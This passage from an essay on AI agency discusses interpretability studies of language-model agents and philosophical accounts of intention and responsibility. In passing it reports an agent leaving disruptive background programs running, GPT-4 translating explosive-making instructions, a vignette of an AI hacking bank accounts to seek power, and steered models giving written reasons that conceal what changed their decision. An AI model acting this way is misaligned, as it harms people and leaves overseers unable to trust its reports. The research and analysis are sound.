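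Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of argument can be circular, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to such a change already assumes that it has a causal model. The warning seems too strong for this experiment, since altering the plans could have made no difference, and the researchers had to check whether it did. But these plans represented what the agent was going to do, which isn't the same as a model of everything its actions could lead to.

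### Acting without a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model, so a robot that can look at a room doesn't need to store a description of it. On his view, all intelligent behaviour can come from continual loops of sensing and acting. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the success of agents trained without explicit models has largely supported him. But they conclude from their theorem that agents trained this way must still learn a model to handle a wide range of long tasks.

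Brooks's position is compatible with the theorem, because he rejected explicit representations and the theorem establishes only that the information is somewhere in the policy. A robot's reactions could be tuned to the probabilities without any part of the robot storing them separately.

Brooks's position is also stronger when a robot can try again. If the goal is to get a battery eventually, the robot can press the buttons in turn until one drops out. This is certain to work whether the left button delivers 80% of the time or 1%, so the robot doesn't need to know which. With the theorem's either-or goals, by contrast, a robot that has committed to getting more than eight batteries can't switch to the other option after three presses deliver nothing. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have had to learn models for a similar reason, because a failed attempt could kill them. A robot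 vacuum can manage without a model of walls because it can bump into one and turn round. This doesn't work with a dog's mess, which the vacuum starts to spread on contact.

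## Beliefs and decisions inside a language model

A language model's choices can reveal some of its goals and some of what it has learned about the world, but not whether it had a particular fact available when it made a particular mistake. To investigate that, researchers can examine the internals of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They have found plenty of stored information about the model's situation and some signs of a process of settling on an action. It has been much harder to show that the model uses this information when it settles on an action.

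### What a probe reads

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *activations*. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, has 2,880 activations per token at each layer. A probe uses one such list to predict a fact about the situation.

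Researchers train a probe by running the model on many situations in which they already know the fact, recording the activations and fitting the probe to most of these records. They then test it on the rest. Suppose a small network operates the two-button robot. When the hopper behind the left button is full, two of the network's activations, (x₁, x₂), are (3, 1) or (2, 0). When it is empty, they are (0, 2) or (1, 3). A probe that calculates x₁ − x₂ and outputs "full" if the result is positive gets all four cases right. This probe is *linear* because it only multiplies activations by fixed weights and adds the results.

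Now suppose the network chooses its button based on a third activation, x₃, which is unrelated to the hopper. The probe is still right every time, but the information it reads has no effect on which button the robot presses.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, gives two more reasons for caution. A probe may detect something that is only correlated with the fact, as a word's frequency is correlated with its part of speech. A powerful enough probe can also score well by fitting noise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one check, which is to train the probe on random labels. If the probe does well on those too, it is probably memorising.

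To test whether a model uses information in its activations, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can add a fixed pattern (*steering*), remove one, or copy in activations from a run on a different input (*activation patching*). In the robot's network, changing x₁ would never change the press.

### A map of the grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written out as text. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and ranged from open floors to mazes. At each step the model saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and moved one cell. It made more mistakes on larger grids and those with more walls.

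On some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained keys and doors even when there was no door. An observer who inferred goals from choices might have concluded that the model wanted the key.

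The researchers then trained probes to identify what was in a cell from its coordinates and the model's activations at the last three tokens before it began to reason. A linear probe was right 39% of the time and a small neural network about 70%. The resulting map often marked several neighbouring cells as the model's position and showed walls unclearly, but its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two steps off on average.

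An inaccurate map could explain some of the model's mistakes. If the goal is directly above the model but the decoded map puts it one column to the right, moving right is a mistake on the real grid but a good move on the map. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistaken moves were optimal on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% in the mazes to 88.4% on grids with few walls. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

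That conclusion needs a comparison with chance. On an open floor, two of the four moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so many mistakes will count as optimal even on a wrong map. The model's moves also fit the real grid better than the decoded map. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the map. We would expect the opposite if the model had been acting on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues point out that they reduced a blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal, and the map did explain more moves when they allowed several candidate positions. But allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

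The researchers used patching to test whether the model used the map that the probes had read. They paired grids that differed only in the position of the model or the goal and that called for different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens where the probes had read the map. Copying all layers at once did change the move, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. This is little evidence that the model used the map, because replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is nearly the same as showing it the other grid.

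The model may still have used its map despite the 456 failures. It could have recovered the original information from the layers and tokens that the edit didn't change, and the right place to edit can be hard to guess. In a rhyming experiment in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), copying activations from a line ending in "joy" into one ending in "bliss" made a model finish the couplet with "toy". In the larger Qwen3 models, such edits worked at the line's last word but had no effect at the line break one token later.

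### The belief-action gap

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 200 runs of the same model, containing 3,194 decisions, on a single 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door. They wanted to distinguish three reasons for a bad move: the model has the wrong idea of where it is, it values the wrong places, or it has suitable beliefs and values but doesn't act on them.

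Probes supplied the beliefs, in the form of a probability for each possible state. For the values, the researchers fitted a number to each state so that the moves the model tended to make led to higher numbers. They then defined the *belief-action gap* as

gap = max over a of E[V(s,a)] − E[V(s,chosen)]

where V(s,a) is the value of the state that action a leads to from state s, and E is an average over the decoded belief. The gap is the value the model gives up by not taking the action that is best according to that belief.

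Suppose the two-button robot is unsure whether an engineer has swapped the deliveries. The left button is worth 8 if there has been no swap and 3 if there has, while the right button is worth 3 if there has been no swap and 8 if there has. If a probe reads a 0.7 probability of no swap, left is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 on average, and right is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.5. A robot that presses right has a gap of 6.5 − 4.5 = 2. A robot that knew whether there had been a swap could always get 8, so knowing would be worth 8 − 6.5 = 1.5.

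| Decoded probability of no swap | Left | Right | Gap if it presses right | Worth of knowing for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

In the grid world, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the decoded belief became less precise. On states outside their training data, the probes identified the model's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

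Some of the fall in the gap may simply come from the belief getting vaguer. In every row of its table, the robot presses the same button, yet its gap shrinks from 2 to 0 because the belief gets vaguer. The value of knowing for certain rises at the same time, and it rose in the grid world as well, from 0.214 to 0.314. The gap also fell in decisions where every probe was right both before and after, but the belief got vaguer in those too. A better test would hold one decoded belief and one set of values fixed and compare the moves made with and without reasoning.

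The values also predicted the model's moves poorly, with an accuracy of 29.2% before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for a random guess among four moves. In a related experiment, the same activations predicted 96.0% of the optimal moves but only 45.4% of the model's own. Because the optimal move depends only on the state, activations that merely identify the state would be enough to predict it, even if the model had never worked out a route. The model might store a better route than it follows, but this result doesn't establish that.

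In three failures that are easier to interpret, the model moved into a wall. When the researchers showed it the same grid and asked whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes. Like the agent that correctly described the trouble its background programs would cause but left them running, the model could give the relevant information when asked. However, the question came in a separate run and may have prompted the model to check something it had not checked when it moved. The three cases, which Okcu and colleagues call illustrative, don't show how common such failures are.

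### When the move is settled

To follow decisions as they formed, Okcu and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and forced it to answer at each point. The *commitment point* is the earliest point from which the forced answer stays the same. If the answers at ten evenly spaced points are right, up, right, right and then up six times, the model commits at the fifth point.

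The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the forced answer changed six times on average before that. The probability of the model's final move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In 753 decisions, the researchers found a sentence that announced the final move. The forced answer had settled before that sentence in 99.87% of these decisions, typically 523 tokens earlier.

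The model usually started writing about candidate moves before it settled on one. It first discussed a candidate move about 30% of the way through the text, and only 37% of decisions settled before that. The commitment point is visible only in hindsight, because even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that the forced answer would change again.

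The steady narrowing is fairly good evidence that the model gradually settles on an action, but it is less clear what drives this process. For 46 of the decisions, the researchers repeatedly asked the model about its surroundings. Only 14 of the 682 changes in its preferred move came with a change in whether one of these answers was correct. That seems to count against the idea that the model changes its move when it corrects a belief. But the six questions covered only the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door, so a model that detected a dead end five cells away could sensibly change its move without changing any of those answers.

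### Editing the reasoning and editing the activations

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the decisions. First they gave the model the prompt from one decision and part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. In 396 such pairs, the forced answer mostly followed the transplanted reasoning. The move that matched the reasoning got an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the actual grid.

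The researchers could often change the model's forced answer by adding one sentence claiming that its second choice was correct. The answer always switched to that choice when the probability of the eventual move was below 0.7, and it switched 62.5% of the time when the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the answer in only 9.6% of cases.

Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, where a probe could predict quite well how decided the model was. Steering towards a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activations in that window at one layer produced the intended move in at most 20.8% of cases.

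The contrast is weaker than it looks because the probe measured how firmly the model favoured some move, while the edits were meant to change which move it favoured. The edits could fail even if the model used all the information the probe detected. Okcu and colleagues also had no edit known to work on this model, so they couldn't confirm that their method could change a move. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), a study of pain and pleasure in a language model's choices, included such a check. Pushing the activations directly towards one answer had a large effect, while pushing them along a direction from pain to pleasure had a modest one.

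Both grid-world studies therefore support the claim that the model stores information about its situation. Okcu and colleagues add decent evidence that the model settles on a move gradually. Neither study shows whether the stored information guides this process.

### From a represented outcome to an action

Other work from 2026 does establish causal links, although each is narrower than the claim that a model acts on what it expects to happen. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that reading a future word from a model's internal state does not prove that the model planned it. A probe could predict the output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though such counting involves no planning. Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans only if its representation of a future word causes it to write that word and shapes the text before it.

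In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, had internal features for "accountant" before it wrote "an". Switching off such features made the correct "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely in cases where a model had failed. So something that represents a later word affects an earlier choice. But the outcome represented is a word the model itself is about to write, which is very different from the effect of deleting a file. When the models wrote rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found little planning of this kind.

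Luo and colleagues found that models often chose a worse move while a probe could identify the best one, and they tried to close that gap. Pushing activations along the direction that the probe read had little consistent effect. They then compared grids in which a given cell was blocked or free, and learned how the activations changed when the values of the moves changed. Adding this learned change, mostly in later layers, altered the models' preferences more reliably.

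The researchers used the probe to decide which move to favour and the learned shift to push the model towards it. On 100 test grids, success rose from 14% to 30% for a small Qwen model, from 59% to 68% for a larger one, and from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B. Some of the improvement may come from a safeguard that replaced moves into known walls with the best valid move. More importantly, the researchers themselves linked the probe's output to the shift. The experiment shows that value-related activations can change what a model does, but not how much the model relies on them without intervention.

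Removing activations is a better test of whether a model relies on them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, put Qwen3-4B in a text maze where a wind would carry it to a tile worth plus or minus 15 points. In some runs, they announced the tile three steps ahead. Announcing the bad tile changed about 41% of the moves before the wind came. They also found a direction in the activations that separated good outcomes from bad ones. Adding a natural amount of this direction changed 3.8% of moves, while adding random directions changed at most 1%.

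Removing that direction only reduced the difference in behaviour between good and bad announcements from 0.313 to 0.303. This representation of the outcome could influence the model's behaviour, but the announcement seems to have worked mainly in some other way. After reinforcement learning in mazes, removing the direction at three layers reduced the announcement's effect by 19%, compared with 2% before the training.

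This is the most direct evidence of the link in question, because a representation of how good a coming event would be contributed to what the model did before the event. The evidence is modest, though, since about four fifths of the effect remained after the removal and the comparison rests on one training run. The model could not stop the wind, so the experiment doesn't show it acting to bring about a better outcome. Li and colleagues also found that readings along the direction differed for the same outcome depending on whether the model had been warned, so the direction doesn't measure value alone.

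A model can also use information about an outcome badly. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven models either answer questions themselves or give up points to consult an expert. At the highest penalty, even a correct expert answer scored less than a wrong answer of the model's own. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases, although they could state the penalty correctly at least 97.4% of the time.

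Part of the models' difficulty was in combining the numbers. They picked the higher-scoring option in 58.5% to 69.0% of numerical trials when given the accuracy and cost values, and in 83.4% to 99.7% when given the two expected scores. In one set of questions, introducing a small charge raised the rate at which Qwen3-4B asked for help by 5 percentage points, and patching the activations at the cost number shifted the model's leaning in the same direction. The represented cost influenced the decision, but in the wrong direction. Evidence of understanding therefore has to show both that a represented value influences the decision and that the influence makes sense.

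### Written reasoning as evidence

Okcu and colleagues' transplants show that a model's written reasoning can be a cause of its action. This is possible because the text a model has already written is part of the input for what it does next. The transplants don't establish whether the text also describes the decision accurately.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two reasoning models decide whether to call a software tool. They applied a linear probe before the model had written any reasoning. Given one case that would end in a tool call and one that wouldn't, the probe ranked the first higher more than 90% of the time. Steering the activations in the direction associated with tool calls changed the decision in up to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, while steering in an unrelated direction changed none.

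The model's reasoning often justified the change. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the tool was for volume, and that it should therefore set the volume to 100. Someone who read only this text would think the model had misunderstood the request, and would have no way of knowing that Esakkiraja and colleagues had steered it towards using a tool.

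GPT-OSS-20B appears to depend more on its reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that, on all but one set of questions, probes applied before the reasoning were considerably less accurate for this model than for models without built-in reasoning. Steering the model before it reasoned rarely changed its answer. The paper suggests that reasoning models work out most of the answer as they write. This is consistent with the grid world, where the model's eventual move had a probability of only 0.34 before any reasoning.

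*Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that had to decide whether to intervene or abstain. With reasoning switched off, a probe of the model's activations on the prompt could predict the decision almost perfectly, and much better than a prediction based on the text alone. With reasoning switched on, the decision was hard to read until near the end. Finding an early decision in one mode therefore doesn't prove that the model also decides early in the other.

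A probe that detects an answer inside a model before the model states it may not be detecting a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) trained a probe to follow a reasoning model through multiple-choice questions. Just before the model first mentioned an option that it would not finally choose, the probe identified that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time. The probe was detecting what the model was about to write. One of the study's control tests failed, so the paper doesn't claim that this holds for reasoning models in general. The same problem could still affect any experiment that interrupts a model halfway through its reasoning and treats the answer it favors at that point as its decision.

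Reasoning can still be useful after a model has settled on a decision, just as people sometimes correct a sum when they check it. In the grid world, words related to checking became nearly four times as frequent after the commitment point. The model was unlikely to change its decision by then, but further reasoning could still have caught an error.

An agent's stated reason for a decision is best treated as a hypothesis, which an examiner can test without looking inside the model. If an agent writes that it turned left because the right-hand path was blocked, the examiner can unblock the path and run the decision again. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) builds a benchmark on this idea. The benchmark changes the fact that should decide the action and checks that the action changes accordingly, then changes irrelevant details and checks that the action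 stays the same. Passing shows that the fact controls the agent's choice, but not whether the agent's written reasoning describes how.

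## Intention, responsibility and moral status

Even when a fact controls an agent's choice, the agent may not have intended all of the results. People usually judge intended harm more harshly than harm someone failed to notice. Attributing a decision to a system therefore has little moral significance until we know which outcomes the system intended, which it foresaw and which it missed.

### Which outcomes an agent intends

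*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by comparing an agent's action with an alternative. The agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose Bob values the payout at 50, the loss of his garage at −20, and the loss of Alice's car, which he feels bad about, at −5. Starting the fire is then worth 50 − 20 − 5 = 25 to him.

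| What happens whatever Bob does | Starting the fire | Leaving the garage alone | Does Bob intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 0 | |
| The insurer pays | 25 | 50 | Yes |
| Alice loses her car | 25 | −5 | No |

Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still want to start it if Alice were going to lose her car anyway.

In symbols, if a is the action the agent took and U is its utility, the agent intended the outcome O if there is an alternative action a′ for which

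E[U|a] ≤ E[U|a′, with O as it would have been under a]

The full definition allows O to be a set of outcomes, provided that no smaller set would do. This matters when an action has several reasons. Suppose a woman gives to charity to help people, to look generous and to reduce her tax. If the donation costs her 2 and each benefit is worth 4, giving is worth 12 − 2 = 10. Keeping the money would be worth 4 if one benefit came anyway, 8 if two did and 12 if all three did. She would keep it only if all three came anyway, so she intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because the set is complete without it.

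Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues borrow the case of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him in that way.

By this definition, the planning machine intends to get a battery when it presses left. If the right button also produced a battery whenever the left one would have, pressing right would be worth 8 + 3 = 11, which is more than 8. Suppose the left button also sounds a buzzer that wakes the owner. The machine doesn't represent the buzzer, so it neither intends nor foresees waking anyone, whereas Bob foresaw what would happen to the car.

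The definition corresponds to what lawyers call direct intent. The law also recognises indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone intends, such as the deaths of passengers when a person blows up a plane for the insurance. So Bob can still be to blame for destroying the car even though he didn't intend to.

Ward and colleagues also turn the definition into a behavioural test, which checks whether an agent changes what it does when the outcome is secured in advance. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to reach a coin. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so it hadn't been running there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

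The test gives the same answers as the definition if the agent responds optimally to every change and changes its behaviour only to gain something. Language models don't clearly meet these conditions. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence indicated that the outcome had already been achieved, but it also named C-4. A prompt that named C-4 without saying what the user knew would help to separate these two effects.

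### The conditions of responsibility

Holding someone morally responsible means treating them as deserving praise or blame for what they did, whether or not the praise or blame does any good. *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI* (Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, 2021) sets out two standard conditions for moral responsibility.

The first is control, which means the agent must be able to detect reasons for and against an action and respond to them. This doesn't require deliberation, since a person who sees a child drowning and jumps in without stopping to think is responding to a reason.

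The second condition is knowledge. The agent must be aware of what it is doing, whether that is right or wrong, what the consequences will be and what else it could do. It needs to foresee only the consequences that a reasonable person would, and only in general terms, such as "this could hurt someone." To be responsible for a wrong action, it needs to know of only one permissible alternative. It doesn't have to be thinking about any of this when it acts. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller favour Neil Levy's view that the agent must be able to recall the information easily and that the information must be guiding its behaviour.

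They argue that artificial systems could meet nearly all of these requirements. A machine can detect that someone needs help from shouts and waving arms, much as people do. It can store which actions are permissible in which circumstances. Trading programs already predict the consequences of buying and selling stocks better than people can.

They think the real obstacle is awareness of an action as one's own. In their example, Marta takes a substance that changes the colour of her nose if she has COVID-19. Bad lighting hides the change, so she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If she doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she learns that Marta is infected but not that she herself is, and it would be wrong to blame her for going. Similarly, a machine could have a complete description of the world, including what every machine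 was doing, and still not know which machine it was.

Philosophers call this first-person knowledge *de se*. Some explain it in terms of conscious experience, while Sebastián has explained its basic form by the role it plays in an organism's efforts to maintain itself. Others deny that it is a special kind of knowledge. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller conclude that whether a machine could be responsible depends on which theory is right.

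### Prediction that doesn't guide action

Their argument moves too quickly over consequences. A trading program may forecast its profits accurately with no information about who loses their savings. And by Levy's standard, even an accurate forecast does not meet the knowledge condition unless it guides what the system does. Ash, which left its background programs running, and the grid-world model that moved into walls both gave correct information when researchers asked, but there is little sign that this information guided what they did.

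First-person knowledge can also be partly tested. Suppose an agent reads in a log that a program called "job 41" is filling a disk, and a second log shows that the agent itself started job 41. An experimenter could check whether the agent stops the job, and whether it leaves an identical job alone when another agent started it. Passing would show that the agent can connect a description of an action with its own conduct, but wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks first-person knowledge requires experience.

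### How people assign cause and blame

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller offer first-person awareness as a speculative explanation for why people resist holding machines responsible. How much people resist seems to depend on the story they hear. In Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants who read about an AI that hacked bank accounts to make money blamed it more than its user. Four further experiments varied the story.

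In the first of these, about 160 people from the UK and the US each read one of three versions. In the low-autonomy version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the medium version, the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack. In the high version, the AI decided for itself to seek power and then hacked the accounts to pay for it. Participants rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

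| AI's autonomy | Cause: AI / user | Blame: AI / user | Able to foresee: AI / user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| Medium | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
| High | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 |

The largest change came when the AI chose the means. Choosing the goal as well made almost no further difference, even though the user in the high version hadn't asked for money.

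Participants rated an AI that was explicitly ordered to hack bank accounts as less able to foresee that money would be stolen than one that thought of hacking by itself, even though the first AI had at least as much reason to expect it. They seem to have rated who chose the hacking rather than who could predict its result.

Another experiment, with 160 people, swapped the roles. Participants gave a person who hacked accounts on an AI's orders a blame rating of about 87, compared with 47 for an AI that did so on a person's orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse. If an AI can't refuse, the control condition supports the lower rating. But some AI models do refuse such requests, so one would have to check whether the system in question can.

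A third experiment added the developer, who either released the AI after tests had shown that it could attack banks or skipped the tests. Participants treated the developer as a major cause in both cases. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. This counts against the worry that people will excuse the company that made an AI when the AI plays a prominent role.

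In the last experiment, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the medium-autonomy version, the average blame assigned to the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. Some of that drop may reflect differences between the participants, since the two groups were in separate experiments and the second was about eight years older on average. Still, it is hard to see how a more detailed description of the software could make the user less blameworthy.

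These ratings are evidence about the people who gave them. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, compares two ways of studying agency to the work of a field biologist, who watches what an unfamiliar creature does, and a physiologist, who studies the mechanisms that make that behavior possible. The participants had less evidence than either, because they had only a short story. To justify blaming the AI, they would have needed to know whether it could respond to reasons against theft and whether information about the victims was available to it when it chose. The ratings may still matter in court because legal decisions about causes often rely on common sense, as Carro and Lagnado point out.

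People could divide responsibility for much of the harm from AI agents, as they already do for cars, without first settling whether an agent can be responsible itself. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a car's maker is responsible for its technical safety, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for maintenance and the authorities for the roads.

### Reflection on reasons

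*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps in the debate over whether machines could be moral agents. One holds that a machine would be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough and of the right kind. The other holds that current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons rather than merely in accordance with them.

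Dung, following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, suggests that acting for reasons may require an agent to represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and approve or reject them. This is a stricter condition than Butlin set for model-based systems. Dung proposes that beliefs and this kind of reflection are together enough for intentional agency, but leaves open whether a simpler system could own its reasons in some other way.

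Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object that strict definitions of agency exclude most animals as well as machines. That is a good reason not to require reflection for agency in general, but a weaker reason not to require it for responsibility, because few people think a cat deserves blame for killing a bird. The person who jumps in to save a child shows that responsible people don't have to reflect each time they act, but she could still reflect on her reasons afterwards.

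Wong reports Elizabeth Anscombe's view that an action is intentional if and only if the agent is in a position to say, from its own perspective, why it acted. A language model can talk about its reasons, but when researchers steered one towards using a volume control, the reason it gave left out the steering that had changed its decision. An agent would give better evidence of reflection if it examined one of its reasons, rejected it and then acted differently in later cases where the same reason applied.

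### Goals of one's own

Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI systems can't be morally responsible because their goals come from people. She imagines software that monitors a patient's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when it is unsure. The software may learn warning signs that nobody programmed into it, but it overestimates the risk because its designers wanted people to seek help. Popa accepts that such a system has minimal agency and can set itself sub-goals, but she traces its main goal to the designers.

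She uses this to answer Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody controls a machine's behaviour well enough to be responsible for it. Suppose a toy robot learns to race around a flat and injures a child. Popa says the gap appears only if we ignore why people built the robot. Its makers wanted it to entertain children, and entertaining them shouldn't make them less safe.

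Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that human beings probably aren't the ultimate source of their decisions either, and that some AI systems have enough leeway to be responsible. The first CoinRun agent suggests a more specific reply, which is that training can produce a goal no designer chose. Its designers wanted it to collect coins, but it learned to run to the end of the level.

Popa could still hold the designers responsible, but for a reason other than the origin of the machine's goals. A dog's owner can be responsible when the dog bites someone, even though the dog was pursuing its own aims. Whether the people behind a machine are responsible is therefore a separate question from whether the machine's goals are its own.

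### A body to maintain

Enactivists require an agent to have something at stake. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) sets out three conditions for agency from Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde. The agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, it must be the source of its own activity, and it must regulate that activity by norms that come from its own need to survive. A Parkinson's tremor comes from within the person but isn't an action, because it doesn't serve any such norm.

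*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that language models don't meet any of the three conditions for agency: they don't produce or maintain themselves, their standards of success come from outside, and they mostly react to input. According to the paper, a model does become more of a source of its own activity when its output feeds back into its input, especially inside an agent with tools.

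Tomczyk replies that an autonomous agent need not be biologically alive, because other processes might produce the same kind of self-maintenance. She argues that a person closely coupled with a computer can already form a single agent, although only the person is alive. She acknowledges that the living person supplies the norms, so the example gives limited support to the claim that artificial systems can be agents.

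Self-maintenance is also an odd requirement for responsibility. A bacterium maintains itself but deserves no blame for what it does, and people deserve credit for actions that endanger their own survival, such as running into a burning building to rescue someone. Self-maintenance may still matter indirectly, because if Sebastián is right that first-person knowledge arises from it, a system with nothing to maintain might be unable to recognise an action as its own.

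### Understanding and experience

Some philosophers argue that agency requires acting for reasons, that acting for reasons requires genuine understanding, and that machines have no such understanding. The Chinese room is the best-known argument for the claim that machines lack understanding. Wong replies that simple creatures may act without reasons or minds, so machines might too. This reply supports the case for artificial agency but not for artificial responsibility, which requires some awareness of right and wrong.

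Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller consider the objection that machines don't understand what makes wrong actions wrong, and so can't express anything moral through their actions. They answer that people who require such understanding model it on conversation, and that GPT-3 could already hold an intelligible conversation. But a system can explain why theft is wrong and still steal, so the more relevant evidence is whether the explanation affects its behaviour.

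They also argue that responsibility requires only *access consciousness* (having information available for reasoning and guiding action), not *phenomenal consciousness* (subjective experience). They cite a survey in which people attributed experience but little agency to frogs, and agency but little experience to God. The survey shows that people distinguish experience from agency, but not that they are right to do so.

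Whether an unconscious system can be responsible for its actions may depend on what responsibility involves. Such a system could explain what it did, correct its mistakes and lose its permissions. But since it can't suffer, it is much less clear how it could deserve to suffer for what it did.

### How the dimensions of agency come apart

Dung prefers to define agency without mentioning consciousness, because otherwise it would be as hard to measure as consciousness is. He describes it along five dimensions:

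- goal-directedness, or seeking some states and avoiding others;
- autonomy, which depends on self-started behaviour and on learning;
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help;
- planning, or making decisions that depend on one another over a long period;
- intentionality, or acting for reasons.

Both people and machines can score high on some of these dimensions and low on others. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, may score high on every dimension except efficacy. In Dung's view, a chatbot without tools has some goal-directedness but no autonomy or efficacy. Bacteria have minimal forms of the first three dimensions and lack the last two.

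Dung treats having goals as a precondition for the other dimensions of agency. A robot that moved entirely at random could start its own movements and push things over, but he wouldn't call it an agent because it has no goals.

One system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, neither the habit machine nor the planning machine has more agency than the other. The planning machine is more goal-directed because it weighs outcomes, and the habit machine is more autonomous because it learns. Asking which of them is "more of an agent" therefore makes sense only if we specify the dimension.

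### Agency as a ground of moral status

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes moral agents, who have responsibilities, from moral patients, who have rights because harm to them matters. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. Something has *moral status* if it matters for its own sake, so an AI system could have moral status without being responsible for anything.

According to the dominant view, moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Several philosophers have suggested that some form of agency might be enough, even without consciousness. Dung uses his dimensions of agency to work out what form that would be, without committing himself to the view.

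Goal-directedness is necessary for moral status based on agency, because a system that doesn't prefer anything has no interests of that kind. It isn't sufficient, because a chess program's pursuit of a queen doesn't show that losing the queen matters to the program. Planning adds long-term interests. Death is arguably bad partly because it frustrates a person's long-term goals, so a system with such goals might have an interest in continuing to exist, but a goal doesn't matter morally just because it is long-term.

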